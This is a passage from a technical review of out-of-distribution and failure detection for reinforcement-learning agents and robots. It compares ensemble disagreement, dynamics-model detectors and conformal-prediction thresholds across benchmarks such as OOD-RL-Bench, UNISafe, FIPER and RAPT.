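Suppose the true value is 4 and two critics estimate 8 and 12. Their average squared error is 40, of which 4 is variance. If both estimate 10, the error is 36 and the variance is zero. High variance therefore implies substantial error, but the critics can also be far off when they agree.

The theory supports the check's refusals better than its approvals, but the robot is put at risk when the check approves deployment. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that critics could agree by coincidence in conditions outside their training. The critics could also share the same mistake, as the members of any ensemble could. Even for refusals, the theory shows at most that the critics' values are wrong, and the policy may still walk safely.

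### Checking once or watching every step

A check before deployment avoids several problems with the alarms in earlier sections. It needs no fallback action, which is useful for a walking robot that can't safely freeze mid-step. A false alarm leads to more training instead of an interrupted run, and the designer can analyse the recordings for as long as needed. But the check can't respond to later changes, such as a wet floor or a worn joint.

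Other work uses different evidence for a similar decision. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* ranks policies without running them on the robot, by applying OOD detection to a fixed set of real-world data. A ranking needs no threshold, but it always puts some policy first, even if every candidate is unsafe. RoboGauge, from *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), tests walking policies across simulators, terrains and difficulty levels to predict how well they will transfer. These tests can miss a problem that none of the simulators include.

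UARL's critics can also serve as an alarm at every step, although Danesh and colleagues tested this only in simulation. They trained a half-cheetah at a friction of 0.5, with repulsive data at 0.6, and switched the friction to 0.8 partway through a run. The critics' variance rose sharply above the normal range. In three comparison methods, H2O, VGDF and RLPD, the variance stayed within the range, which the researchers count as a failure to detect the change. But those methods had trained on data from the friction of 0.8, so the lack of a rise may have been correct.

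The tests on the simulated ANYmal used added mass above the final training range or friction below it. UARL's variance clearly separated these runs from normal ones, while ordinary PPO's variance overlapped heavily between the two. This comparison is more informative because the altered conditions were new to both agents, although only UARL's critics had been trained to disagree about changes of this kind.

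A threshold that works for a single check may raise too many false alarms when applied at every time step. If 5% of normal time steps exceed it and the controller acts 50 times a second, a normal 60-second walk will contain about 150 false alarms. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a filter that steers robots away from danger while they operate. The filter's uncertainty threshold is set by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to guarantee an error rate.

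## Benchmarks: how ensemble disagreement compares with other detectors

A Q-network receives only the current state and action, so the walking robot's critics could respond to a heavier body only after the added weight had changed the robot's posture or movement. A model that predicts the next state can reveal a change in weight sooner, because a program can compare each prediction with the state that follows.

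Suppose a fault on a simulated lander makes the left engine fire when the agent commands the right one to slow a rotation. The command would normally lower the rotation speed by 0.02 radians per second in one step, but the speed rises by 0.02 instead, so a dynamics model's prediction is wrong by 0.04. If the model's usual error is 0.002, the fault is clear after one step. The members of a Q-ensemble still receive an ordinary state and action, so their spread is the same as it would be without the fault. If the rotation speed starts at 0.05 and training covered speeds up to 0.30, the lander takes 13 steps to leave that range.

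This comparison works only if the model receives the action the agent commanded. If it received the action the engines carried out, its error in predicting the movement would stay small.

Dynamics models have the opposite weakness. A lander that starts in a part of the sky it never visited in training still falls and turns in the usual way, so a model that generalises well will predict its movement correctly even if the agent has not learned to land from there. The members of a Q-ensemble may well disagree there.

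### OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes several earlier benchmarks for detectors of distribution shift. In one, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed physical parameters in some environments and corrupted the images in others. Of the three uncertainty methods they tested, ensembles detected the changes best and most consistently across environments. This result doesn't show how ensembles compare with detectors that check a model's predictions.

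OOD-RL-Bench compares ensemble disagreement with other detectors, using a DQN agent trained for 210,000 steps on LunarLander-v3. The agent averages a return of about 230, enough to count as solving the task. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. They then recorded 20 runs for each of nine kinds of fault, with the fault starting at step 166.

The ensemble in this benchmark predicts next states, not Q-values. If member $m$ predicts $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ and the average prediction is $\bar s_{t+1}$, the disagreement score is

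$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\big\rVert^2.$$

The strongest competitor is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It is also an ensemble, but each member predicts a range of possible next states. The detector draws $K$ samples from each member and takes the distance from the real next state to the nearest sample:

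$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2.$$

Only PEDM's score uses the real next state $s_{t+1}$. Disagreement about the next state, like Q-value spread, depends only on the current state and action, so neither can change at the moment the physics changes. They may respond differently after that, because Q-networks can ignore details of the state that don't affect the reward, and their training targets can carry disagreement about later states back to earlier ones. The benchmark's results are therefore only indirect evidence about Q-value spread.

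The training data differ too. The next-state models learned from at most 15,000 transitions, all from flights by the trained agent. A Q-ensemble would normally learn from the agent's whole training, including its early crashes, so fewer states would be new to it.

The table gives each detector's average over the nine faults. The last column shows the percentage of normal steps a detector would flag if its threshold were set low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. Random guessing would flag about 95% of normal steps.

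| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% |
| Time-series features | Unusual averages, slopes and similar statistics over recent steps | 0.839 | 38% |
| Kernel density | How rare the state is in normal runs | 0.730 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance of predicted next states | 0.720 | 64% |
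| Autoencoder | Error in compressing and rebuilding the input | 0.705 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average normal input | 0.649 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | How quickly similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 74% |
| CUSUM | Running total of deviations from normal | 0.495 | 81% |

Disagreement ranks fourth on average, well behind the top two detectors, but results vary widely between faults. At 95% detection, disagreement flagged 6% of normal steps for the fault it handled best and 94% for the one it handled worst, which is about as bad as guessing.

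The researchers added five of the faults to recordings of normal flights. They added noise to the readings, set some to zero, shuffled some in time, moved them all to a new range or delayed them by up to ten steps. For each of the first four faults, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.997. Delayed readings were much harder to detect because each one is a normal state from a few steps earlier. The best AUROC for that fault was 0.697, from PEDM.

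The other four faults occurred during the flight, so the agent had to react to them. PEDM was the best detector for three of these, in which the lander moved further than it should at each step. Its AUROC was 0.927 when the change was sudden, 0.869 when it came on over 200 steps, and only 0.636 when it affected just the main engine. AUROC also rose with the size of the movements, from 0.608 when they were 15% larger than normal to 0.927 when they were 2.2 times their normal size.

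Kernel density detected the stuck engine best, with an AUROC of 0.919, even though this fault seems an ideal case for a dynamics model. The fault soon pushed the lander into rare states, and kernel density responds to those directly. PEDM can detect an error only when the stuck engine differs from the commanded one, whereas the lander's position can stay unusual throughout. So a signal that depends only on the current state can detect some broken actuators well, but not immediately. Kernel density took 45 steps on average to raise an alarm.

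### Disagreement fault by fault

Mittag and colleagues published separate results for disagreement on individual faults in a November 2026 follow-up. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* compares 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The table shows AUROC for disagreement, then for PEDM, in three of the environments. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upwards, and Breakout is a simplified version of the video game.

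| Fault | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements too large | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.73 |
| Movements gradually growing too large | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| Movements too small after one kind of action | not tested | 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.60 |
| Delayed readings | 0.52 / 0.73 | not tested | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.67 / 0.93 | not tested | 0.91 / 0.88 |

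In LunarLander and Acrobot, ensemble disagreement hardly detected changes in movement, while PEDM often detected them well. We would expect this failure from the example of the stuck engine, and Q-value spread should fail in the same way.

Breakout is the exception, possibly because the researchers introduced the fault there by altering the observations, whereas in the other two environments they changed the simulated physics. The altered observations may include screens that no normal game could produce, which an ensemble can detect from the input alone.

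Disagreement did better on the four faults that the researchers could test in all six environments than on the rest. These four were noise, missing readings, readings moved to a new range, and stuck actuators. Disagreement averaged 0.864 on them, against 0.917 for PEDM. Over the 15 other combinations of fault and environment, it averaged 0.66 and PEDM 0.79. But three of the four faults corrupt the readings, and only the stuck actuator changes what actions do.

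The researchers chose the faults independently of the detectors. Before testing any detector, they measured how much each setting of each fault altered the run in each environment, then fixed five levels of severity. They excluded 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, some because a higher setting had a smaller effect. Delayed readings and faults tied to one kind of action were excluded in four of the six environments, so most of the results omit some of the faults that are hardest for ensemble disagreement to detect.

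### Scores that rise during normal runs

Detector scores can change during a run even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 at the start of every normal flight to 1 at the end. If a researcher labels every step after step 166 as faulty and compares those steps with the earlier ones, the detector gets a perfect AUROC of 1 on a flight with no fault, because its score depends only on elapsed time.

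Mittag and colleagues tested for this by giving normal flights the same false labels. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812, and disagreement scored between 0.64 and 0.68, although there was nothing to detect. One correction subtracts this baseline from the detector's ordinary score:

$$\text{adjusted AUROC} = \text{raw AUROC} - \text{AUROC on normal runs} + 0.5,$$

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. Lyapunov divergence had a raw average of 0.901, so its adjusted score is about 0.59.

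For their main results, they used a more direct method. They paired each faulty run with a normal run that had the same random seed, and compared the faulty run's score at step 300 only with scores from the same period of the normal run. This lowered the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, and that of PEDM from 0.935 to 0.874. All the AUROCs in the tables above were computed this way.

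Runs matched by time can still be in different situations. After a fault, one lander may be near the ground while the one in the matched run is still high up. Part of a detector's score could then come from detecting this difference in height, even if both heights are familiar.

In the November study, eight of the 15 detectors drifted significantly on normal runs, including PEDM but not ensemble disagreement. The July result came from one LunarLander agent, while the November result pooled 60 agents across six environments, so disagreement may drift in some tasks and not in others.

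Q-value spread can drift even without distribution shift, because the remaining return shrinks as a run nears its end. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for 500 steps with a discount of 0.99, and the standard deviation of the ensemble members' estimates is always 2% of their mean. The standard deviation is about 2.0 at the start, 0.8 with 50 steps left and 0.2 with ten left. A threshold of 2.5 would never cause a false alarm, but it would miss an anomaly that tripled the spread near the end. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, as in the simulated truck, removes this drift.

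A designer can also compare each score with the normal average for the same time step. In the November study, this raised the new detector's AUROC by 0.009 and triggered its alarms 16 steps earlier. The comparison requires normal runs to follow roughly the same schedule, as they do in landing but not in driving through traffic.

### A good ranking and a late alarm

PEDM had the best AUROC in the July benchmark but was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334. It was slow because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. When the lander's movements suddenly became too large, PEDM took 297 steps to raise an alarm. The detector based on time-series features took 27 steps, and its AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.899 against 0.927.

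The maximum normal score is a strict threshold, and it gets stricter as the normal data grow. With 5,000 independent normal scores, a new normal score has a 1 in 5,001 chance of exceeding them all, which gives about one false alarm per ten 500-step runs. With 50,000 scores, there would be about one per 100 runs, but the detector would miss more shifts.

In the November study, PEDM had an average delay of 12.5 steps with its threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores. Disagreement took 27.1 steps with the same rule. The faults and environments were different, so the threshold may not account for all of PEDM's improvement.

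These short delays come with frequent false alarms. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of normal steps set off the alarm, or 25 in a 500-step run. If those false alarms were independent, a detector that ignored the fault completely would have an average delay of about 20 steps, which is shorter than the 27 for disagreement. Real false alarms come in runs, so the wait for one is usually longer, but some of the measured delays must end with a false alarm rather than a real detection. The July results contain a clear case, in which CUSUM was the quickest detector for the main engine fault, at 146 steps, even though its AUROC of 0.470 was worse than guessing.

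### The November detector

The new detector in the November study, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), uses two models. The forward model $q_f$ gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and action. The reverse model $q_r$ gives the probability of the current state, given the next state and the same action. ACTI subtracts one log-probability from the other:

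$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

Some normal transitions are hard to predict in both directions, such as a leg hitting the ground. Mittag and colleagues hoped that these difficulties would cancel out and leave only the real anomalies. The detector then measures how far $i_t$ lies from its normal average $\mu(t)$ at that time step, in units of the normal standard deviation $\sigma(t)$:

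$$z_t = \frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$.

ACTI had the best average AUROC of the 15 detectors, 0.958. At 95% detection, it flagged 13% of normal steps, compared with 22% for PEDM and 35% for ensemble disagreement. Its lead was largest for the mildest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

The reverse model was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had about the same AUROC and raised alarms two steps sooner, and the researchers recommend it over ACTI. Averaging over 20 steps helped most, raising AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity but delaying alarms by four steps. Giving the models the agent's commanded action as input raised AUROC by only 0.010. The agents nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the action carried little extra information.

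ACTI's average lead over PEDM was 0.041, about as much as averaging contributed. The disagreement score wasn't averaged in this way, so part of its deficit may come from noise that averaging could easily remove. But averaging wouldn't help much where disagreement scored close to 0.5, because there is hardly any signal to recover.

No published test seems to compare Q-value spread with a dynamics model on the same faults. OOD-RL-Bench would make one fairly easy to run, since it accepts any detector that can learn from normal runs and score each step. A fair test would average both scores over the same number of steps and set both thresholds at the same percentile. It would also need unfamiliar states with normal physics, where Q-value spread should do better. The spread takes almost no extra computation for an agent that already has a Q-ensemble, so it might be worth keeping even if the dynamics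 model performed better overall.

### What counts as out-of-distribution?

A detector's score depends on which cases are labeled OOD, and researchers label them differently. Sedlmeier and colleagues, who proposed UBOOD, label every state-action pair outside the training data as OOD. By that definition, a lander whose engine has just stuck is still in-distribution, so a Q-ensemble should not raise an alarm. OOD-RL-Bench labels every step after the fault as OOD, so it would count the lack of an alarm as a miss.

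Haider and colleagues (2023) call for an alarm in situations that an agent has never seen and doesn't know how to handle. The second condition matters because an agent may cope well with a slightly heavier load. PEDM can't check whether the agent can handle a situation, since its score measures only prediction error.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish state-based OOD, where the agent reaches a state it met too rarely in training, from environment-based OOD, where the same action in the same state has different consequences. They point out that detectors of changed transitions can't identify unfamiliar states. Q-value spread is suited to state-based OOD and PEDM to environment-based OOD, so a benchmark made up mostly of one kind will favour the matching detector. The critics trained to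 disagree about changed body mass were an attempt to detect both kinds with one signal.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) distinguish sensor faults from changes in the environment. They argue that benchmarks should include errors that persist over time, and they found that the leading detectors failed on these. Suppose a height sensor's error at each step is 0.95 times the previous error plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The total error grows to a standard deviation of 3.2 cm, but it changes by only about 1 cm from one step to the next. Independent errors of the same size would change by about 4.5 cm. Persistent errors are therefore harder to detect by checking one transition at a time.

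Their own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over a window of readings and scores how easily each window can be isolated from normal ones. It beat the existing detectors in their tests. In the November study it averaged 0.905, slightly below PEDM, and took about 18 milliseconds per transition, roughly 6,000 times as long as ensemble disagreement.

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) lists further definitions. The strictest, which is close to UBOOD's, makes guarantees easy to give but leaves no room for generalisation. Others compare single states, whole trajectories, the process that produces them, or the task. One treats two situations as similar if they lead to similar future rewards. This definition comes closest to Q-values, but their spread does not measure it, because ensemble members can agree that an unfamiliar state is worth 50 points, or disagree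 about a state that is worth the same as a familiar one.

A designer could also use Q-values to check transitions, by comparing each estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If an agent expects 50 points, receives 1 and then expects only 30, something has probably gone wrong. But this check requires the reward at every step, and Haider and colleagues note that a deployed agent usually doesn't receive it.

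### Does detection make the agent safer?

The same 2024 study tested whether alarms come early enough to prevent accidents. A simulated robot arm with seven joints had to pick up a box and move it to a target. An accident meant dropping the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. After training, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and had no accidents.

The researchers then made five changes, one at a time, and ran 100 episodes with each. They compared PEDM with a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance from the current state to the closest state in the normal data, and with a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead. None of the three detectors used Q-values. Each detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores on held-out normal data.

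To find out how early an alarm had to come to be useful, the researchers replayed every accident from the same starting conditions. They stopped the arm one step before the accident, then two steps before, and so on until stopping prevented it. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came before the last moment at which stopping would have worked. The table shows the results for PEDM.

| Change | AUROC | Successful episodes | Accidents | Accidents with a timely alarm | Harmless episodes with an alarm |
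|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 0.99 | 14 | 52 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 0.78 | 82 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 0.98 | 56 | 36 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 0.77 | 89 | 12 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moving by itself | 0.98 | 44 | 68 | 29% | 100% |

AUROC was a poor guide to safety. It was 0.98 for both the sphere and the moving box, but PEDM gave a timely alarm before 81% of accidents with the sphere and only 29% with the moving box. For the box near the edge, AUROC was 0.77, yet PEDM gave a timely alarm before 75% of accidents.

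With the moving box, the fallback of stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, however early the alarm came. The box kept moving after the arm had stopped, so it may have slid off the table. Across all five changes, stopping could have prevented 151 of 198 accidents. To prevent an accident, the arm had to stop an average of 10 to 20 steps beforehand, depending on the change.

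The best detector also depended on what had changed. When the box started near the edge, which was an unusual position, the nearest-neighbour detector gave a timely alarm before 92% of accidents. When the box was heavy, it did so before only 10%, compared with 43% for PEDM, because the box looked normal until the arm tried to lift it. Q-value spread would probably show the same pattern, since it also depends on the current state and not on whether the box moves as expected.

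The percentages for PEDM correspond to timely alarms in 122 of the 198 episodes with accidents, and alarms in 227 of the 302 changed episodes without accidents. The alarms therefore did little to distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is overly sensitive as a test of danger.

Those extra alarms matter more when the agent would have done well without them. The arm moved the large box successfully in only 14 of 100 episodes, so stopping it nearly every time would have prevented almost every accident and few successes. With the box near the edge, the arm succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes. There, PEDM would have warned of 9 accidents in time but interrupted 46 harmless episodes.

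The researchers calculated these figures by combining the alarm times with the replays, and never ran an agent that stopped when its detector raised an alarm. They assumed that if stopping at one moment is safe, stopping earlier is safe too. That may not hold for an arm gripping a box, which could drop the box if it stopped halfway through the grip but hold it securely if it stopped a few steps later.

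## Robot failure monitors: what a threshold set on normal runs can guarantee

The detectors on the simulated robot arm used the 99th percentile of normal scores as their threshold, which doesn't by itself guarantee how often a new normal run will set off the alarm. Several robot monitors from 2025 and 2026 use conformal prediction, which does provide that guarantee. It works with any score that tends to be higher in less familiar situations, including the spread of an ensemble's Q-values.

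### The conformal rule

Suppose a designer lets a trained agent complete $M$ normal rollouts that played no part in its training, and records the highest score in each. Let $\delta$ be the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm in a rollout. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $M$ recorded values, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The alarm goes off at any step whose score exceeds the threshold.

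The guarantee requires the rollouts to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the $M$ recorded rollouts and the new one is equally likely. Independent rollouts under the same conditions meet this requirement. The new rollout's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places in the ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only in the top $M+1-k$ places. Therefore

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{M+1-k}{M+1} \le \delta.$$

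For example, with 39 rollouts and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 38. A new normal rollout sets off the alarm if it ranks in the top two of all 40 rollouts, which has a 5% chance.

The $k$-th smallest value exists only if $k$ is at most $M$. This requires $(M+1)(1-\delta) \le M$, or

$$M \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1.$$

A limit of 5% therefore needs at least 19 normal rollouts, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99. With fewer rollouts, the guarantee holds only if the threshold is infinite, which means the alarm never goes off.

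The limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 19 rollouts and a 5% limit, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If scores vary continuously, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for 38% of possible calibration sets ($0.95^{19}$) and exceeds 10% for 14% of them. With 99 rollouts and the same limit, the rate exceeds 10% for only 2.5% of sets.

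Agia applies conformal prediction to STAC, a monitor for robots that plan several actions ahead and replan before finishing them. STAC measures how much successive plans differ over the steps they share and adds up these differences during the run. This total never falls, so it is highest at the end of the run. The threshold comes from the final totals of successful runs, which limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. However, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that running totals raise the alarm late. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so much of the detection is due to their length.

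### Counting steps or counting rollouts

The conformal rule uses one value per rollout because the steps within a rollout resemble each other. A hundred rollouts of 50 steps contain 5,000 scores, but they carry much less information than 5,000 independent ones.

The false-alarm rate per rollout also depends on how the false alarms cluster, as in the gridworld example. If a share $p$ of normal steps exceeds the threshold, the share of $T$-step rollouts with at least one false alarm can range from $p$, when the false alarms fill whole rollouts, to $Tp$, when each occurs in a different rollout (or to 100%, if $Tp$ is larger). For example, if 1% of normal steps exceed the threshold and each rollout has 50 steps, between 1% and 50% of rollouts could contain a false alarm.

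Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, report false-alarm rates for a monitor that tracks the objects a robot is handling. With the false-alarm limit set to 5%, the monitor flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps. With the limit at 99%, it flagged only 10% to 15%. The limit applies to whole runs and the measured rates count steps, so the two needn't agree, although the paper describes the difference as a mismatch. They also left out the correction that replaces $M$ with $M+1$, and therefore treat the limit as approximate. Their main results after calibration are averages over limits from 80% to 95%, at which most normal runs could contain a false alarm.

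### A safety filter based on ensemble disagreement

The monitor in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, called UNISafe, is the closest of these systems to a Q-value alarm. It uses a world model, a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change after an action. The model works with a compressed description of the camera images, called a latent state. An ensemble of $K$ further networks predicts the next latent state, with each member $f_k$ giving a probability distribution. The score is

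$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. If all the members predict the same noisy outcome, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If they predict different outcomes, the combined distribution is wider than its parts and the score rises. The score therefore responds to epistemic uncertainty and largely ignores randomness that the members agree on.

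To make the threshold less sensitive to isolated spikes, the researchers apply the conformal rule to a high quantile of the scores in each calibration run instead of the maximum. If the quantile excludes the top 5% of steps and the conformal rule allows a 5% error rate, a new normal run has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its steps below the threshold. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the share of runs with any false alarm, because a 200-step run could contain ten false alarms and still meet the condition. Across all normal runs, up to 9.75% of steps could exceed the threshold, if every step did so in 5% of the runs and 5% of steps did so in the rest.

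UNISafe intervenes before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation. It counts any predicted transition above the threshold as a failure, just as it does dropping a block, and learns from which states the robot can still avoid every failure. The filter replaces any proposed action that would take the robot into, or close to, a state from which it can't avoid failure.

In a test with a simulated car, the researchers could calculate exactly which states were safe. The calibrated filter accepted 93% of the safe states and identified 95% of the unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of safe states accepted to 98% but cut the share of unsafe states identified to 43%. The conformal rule did not guarantee the 95% detection rate, because the calibration runs contained no unsafe states.

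In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and the score $u$ | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
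| Known failures and the variance of the members' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The variance of the members' predictions is the measure most like Q-value spread. Using it led to slightly fewer failures than using $u$, but the filter intervened so often that the robot did not finish in 28% of runs. The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga. They replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, and the tower collapsed less often with the filter on.

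The conformal guarantee applies only to detecting unfamiliar transitions, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't limit how often the robot fails. The filter also changes how the robot moves, so filtered runs aren't exchangeable with the recorded ones.

None of these monitors applies a conformal threshold to the spread of a Q-value ensemble, but doing so would be straightforward. For the simulated truck, the designer would freeze the ensemble, run it on new normal drives with the alarm off, and record the highest coefficient of variation for the agent's preferred action in each drive. The conformal rule would then limit the share of normal drives in which the alarm ever changes an action. The guarantee holds even though an intervention affects the rest of the drive, because up to the first intervention the drive is the same as it would be with the alarm off.

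### Thresholds that vary over time

A constant threshold works poorly when scores change predictably during a normal run, as in the earlier example where the spread fell from 2.0 to 0.2. A conformal band solves this problem. The designer uses some of the calibration rollouts to compute the average score $\mu_t$ and a typical width $w_t$ at each time step. In each of the other rollouts, the designer finds the largest value of $(u_t-\mu_t)/w_t$, where $u_t$ is the score at time $t$, and applies the conformal rule to these values. If the rule returns $q$, the threshold at time $t$ is

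$$\mu_t + q\,w_t.$$

Each rollout still contributes one number, so the proof is unchanged. If the width equals the average and $q$ is 0.5, the threshold in the example is 3.0 at the start and 0.3 near the end.

Another method sets a separate percentile threshold at each time step. This doesn't limit the false-alarm rate per rollout, because a normal rollout has a new chance to exceed the threshold at every step. Römer and colleagues compared the methods in FIPER, a failure monitor for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. FIPER raises an alarm only when the camera images are unfamiliar and the robot's possible next actions are unusually scattered. The table shows averages over five tasks, with false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%.

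| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% of maximum run length |
| Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |

The main FIPER results use the separate percentiles, which detected the most failures and raised the earliest alarms but have no guarantee. The methods with a guarantee still raised false alarms in more than 10% of successful runs. The proof allows this because it covers only successful runs like those in the calibration set, and some of these runs involved changed objects or positions.

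The calibration sets were also too small for some of the limits. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Ten runs can't support a limit below 9.1%, so 10% was the only tested limit they could support. The band divides the ten runs into two groups of five, and five runs can't support a limit below 17%. The researchers also trained the image detector on the calibration runs, although they note that the proof requires separate data.

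In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) calibrated their monitors on only seven normal runs of a two-armed robot handling data-centre cables. With their false-alarm limit of 15%, the conformal threshold is the highest of the seven scores, and on average 87.5% of new normal runs should stay below it. Over 32 random splits of 14 normal runs, their best monitor raised no alarm on 87.9% of normal runs and detected 95.1% of failures.

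The conformal rule should raise no alarm on about 87.5% of normal runs, whatever score the monitor uses, but a baseline with random scores raised no alarm on only 55%. Ward and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to the small number of runs. With so few runs, individual splits do vary widely, but randomly splitting the same 14 runs makes them exchangeable, so the average across splits should still be close to 87.5%. The calibration of the weaker monitors therefore probably differed in some way from the basic rule.

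### Four rules on the same scores

Suppose a designer records the highest score in each of 20 normal rollouts. Fifteen of these invented scores run from 0.4 to 1.8 in steps of 0.1, and the other five are 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0. The 20 scores have a mean of 1.51 and a standard deviation of 0.88. The table applies four threshold rules to them. The mean plus one standard deviation is the gridworld rule, and the 99th percentile resembles the thresholds that the driving researchers took from normal test drives. The last column shows how many of five invented shifted rollouts each rule misses. These rollouts have highest scores of 2.6, 3.2, 3.9, 4.5 and 6.0, which none of the rules used to set a threshold.

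| Rule | Threshold | Calibration rollouts above it | False-alarm rate for new normal rollouts | Shifted rollouts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 2.39 | 3 of 20 | depends on the distribution | 0 of 5 |
| 99th percentile | 3.81 | 1 of 20 | between 4.8% and 9.5% | 2 of 5 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 0 of 20 | 4.8% | 3 of 5 |
| Conformal, 10% limit | 3.0 | 1 of 20 | 9.5% | 1 of 5 |

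With only 20 calibration rollouts, a threshold at the 99th percentile has an expected false-alarm rate between 4.8% and 9.5% on new rollouts, rather than 1%, because the usual formula places that percentile between the two highest values. A threshold at the maximum produces no false alarms in the calibration set, but its expected rate on new rollouts is 4.8%. A conformal rule with a limit of 1% would return no threshold, because 20 rollouts are too few.

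The advantage of the conformal rule is that the designer can choose the false-alarm limit in advance and check whether there is enough data to support it. It is no better than the other three rules at separating normal rollouts from shifted ones, since all four use the same scores.

### When normal conditions change

The guarantee no longer holds when new normal runs stop resembling the calibration runs. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment or in operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as possible causes. The length of a run also matters, because a longer run has more chances to exceed the threshold.

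In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that checks a humanoid robot's sensor readings 50 times a second. The monitor learns from simulation which readings to expect and scores how improbable each new one is. They set each reading's threshold at its highest normal score plus five standard deviations. They considered conformal prediction a poor fit because the monitor needs many separate thresholds, rare spikes occur in normal operation, and false alarms have to be extremely rare. In simulation, they aimed for a false alarm in 0.5% of runs, which would require at least 199 normal rollouts to set a single conformal threshold.

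On the real robot, Munn and colleagues set the thresholds from three one-minute runs. Combined with a simple check for readings outside their normal range, the monitor detected 56 of 63 anomalies and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. The false alarm came during a ten-minute run, ten times as long as each calibration run. One false alarm in only 15 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 28%.

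RAPT can take its thresholds from either simulated or real runs. Thresholds from simulation expose any difference between the simulated robot and the real one. Recalibrating on real runs removes alarms caused by constant differences, so only new problems stand out. During setup, the monitor revealed that the controllers in the robot's wrists were badly tuned. If the calibration runs had contained this fault, the monitor would have treated it as normal.

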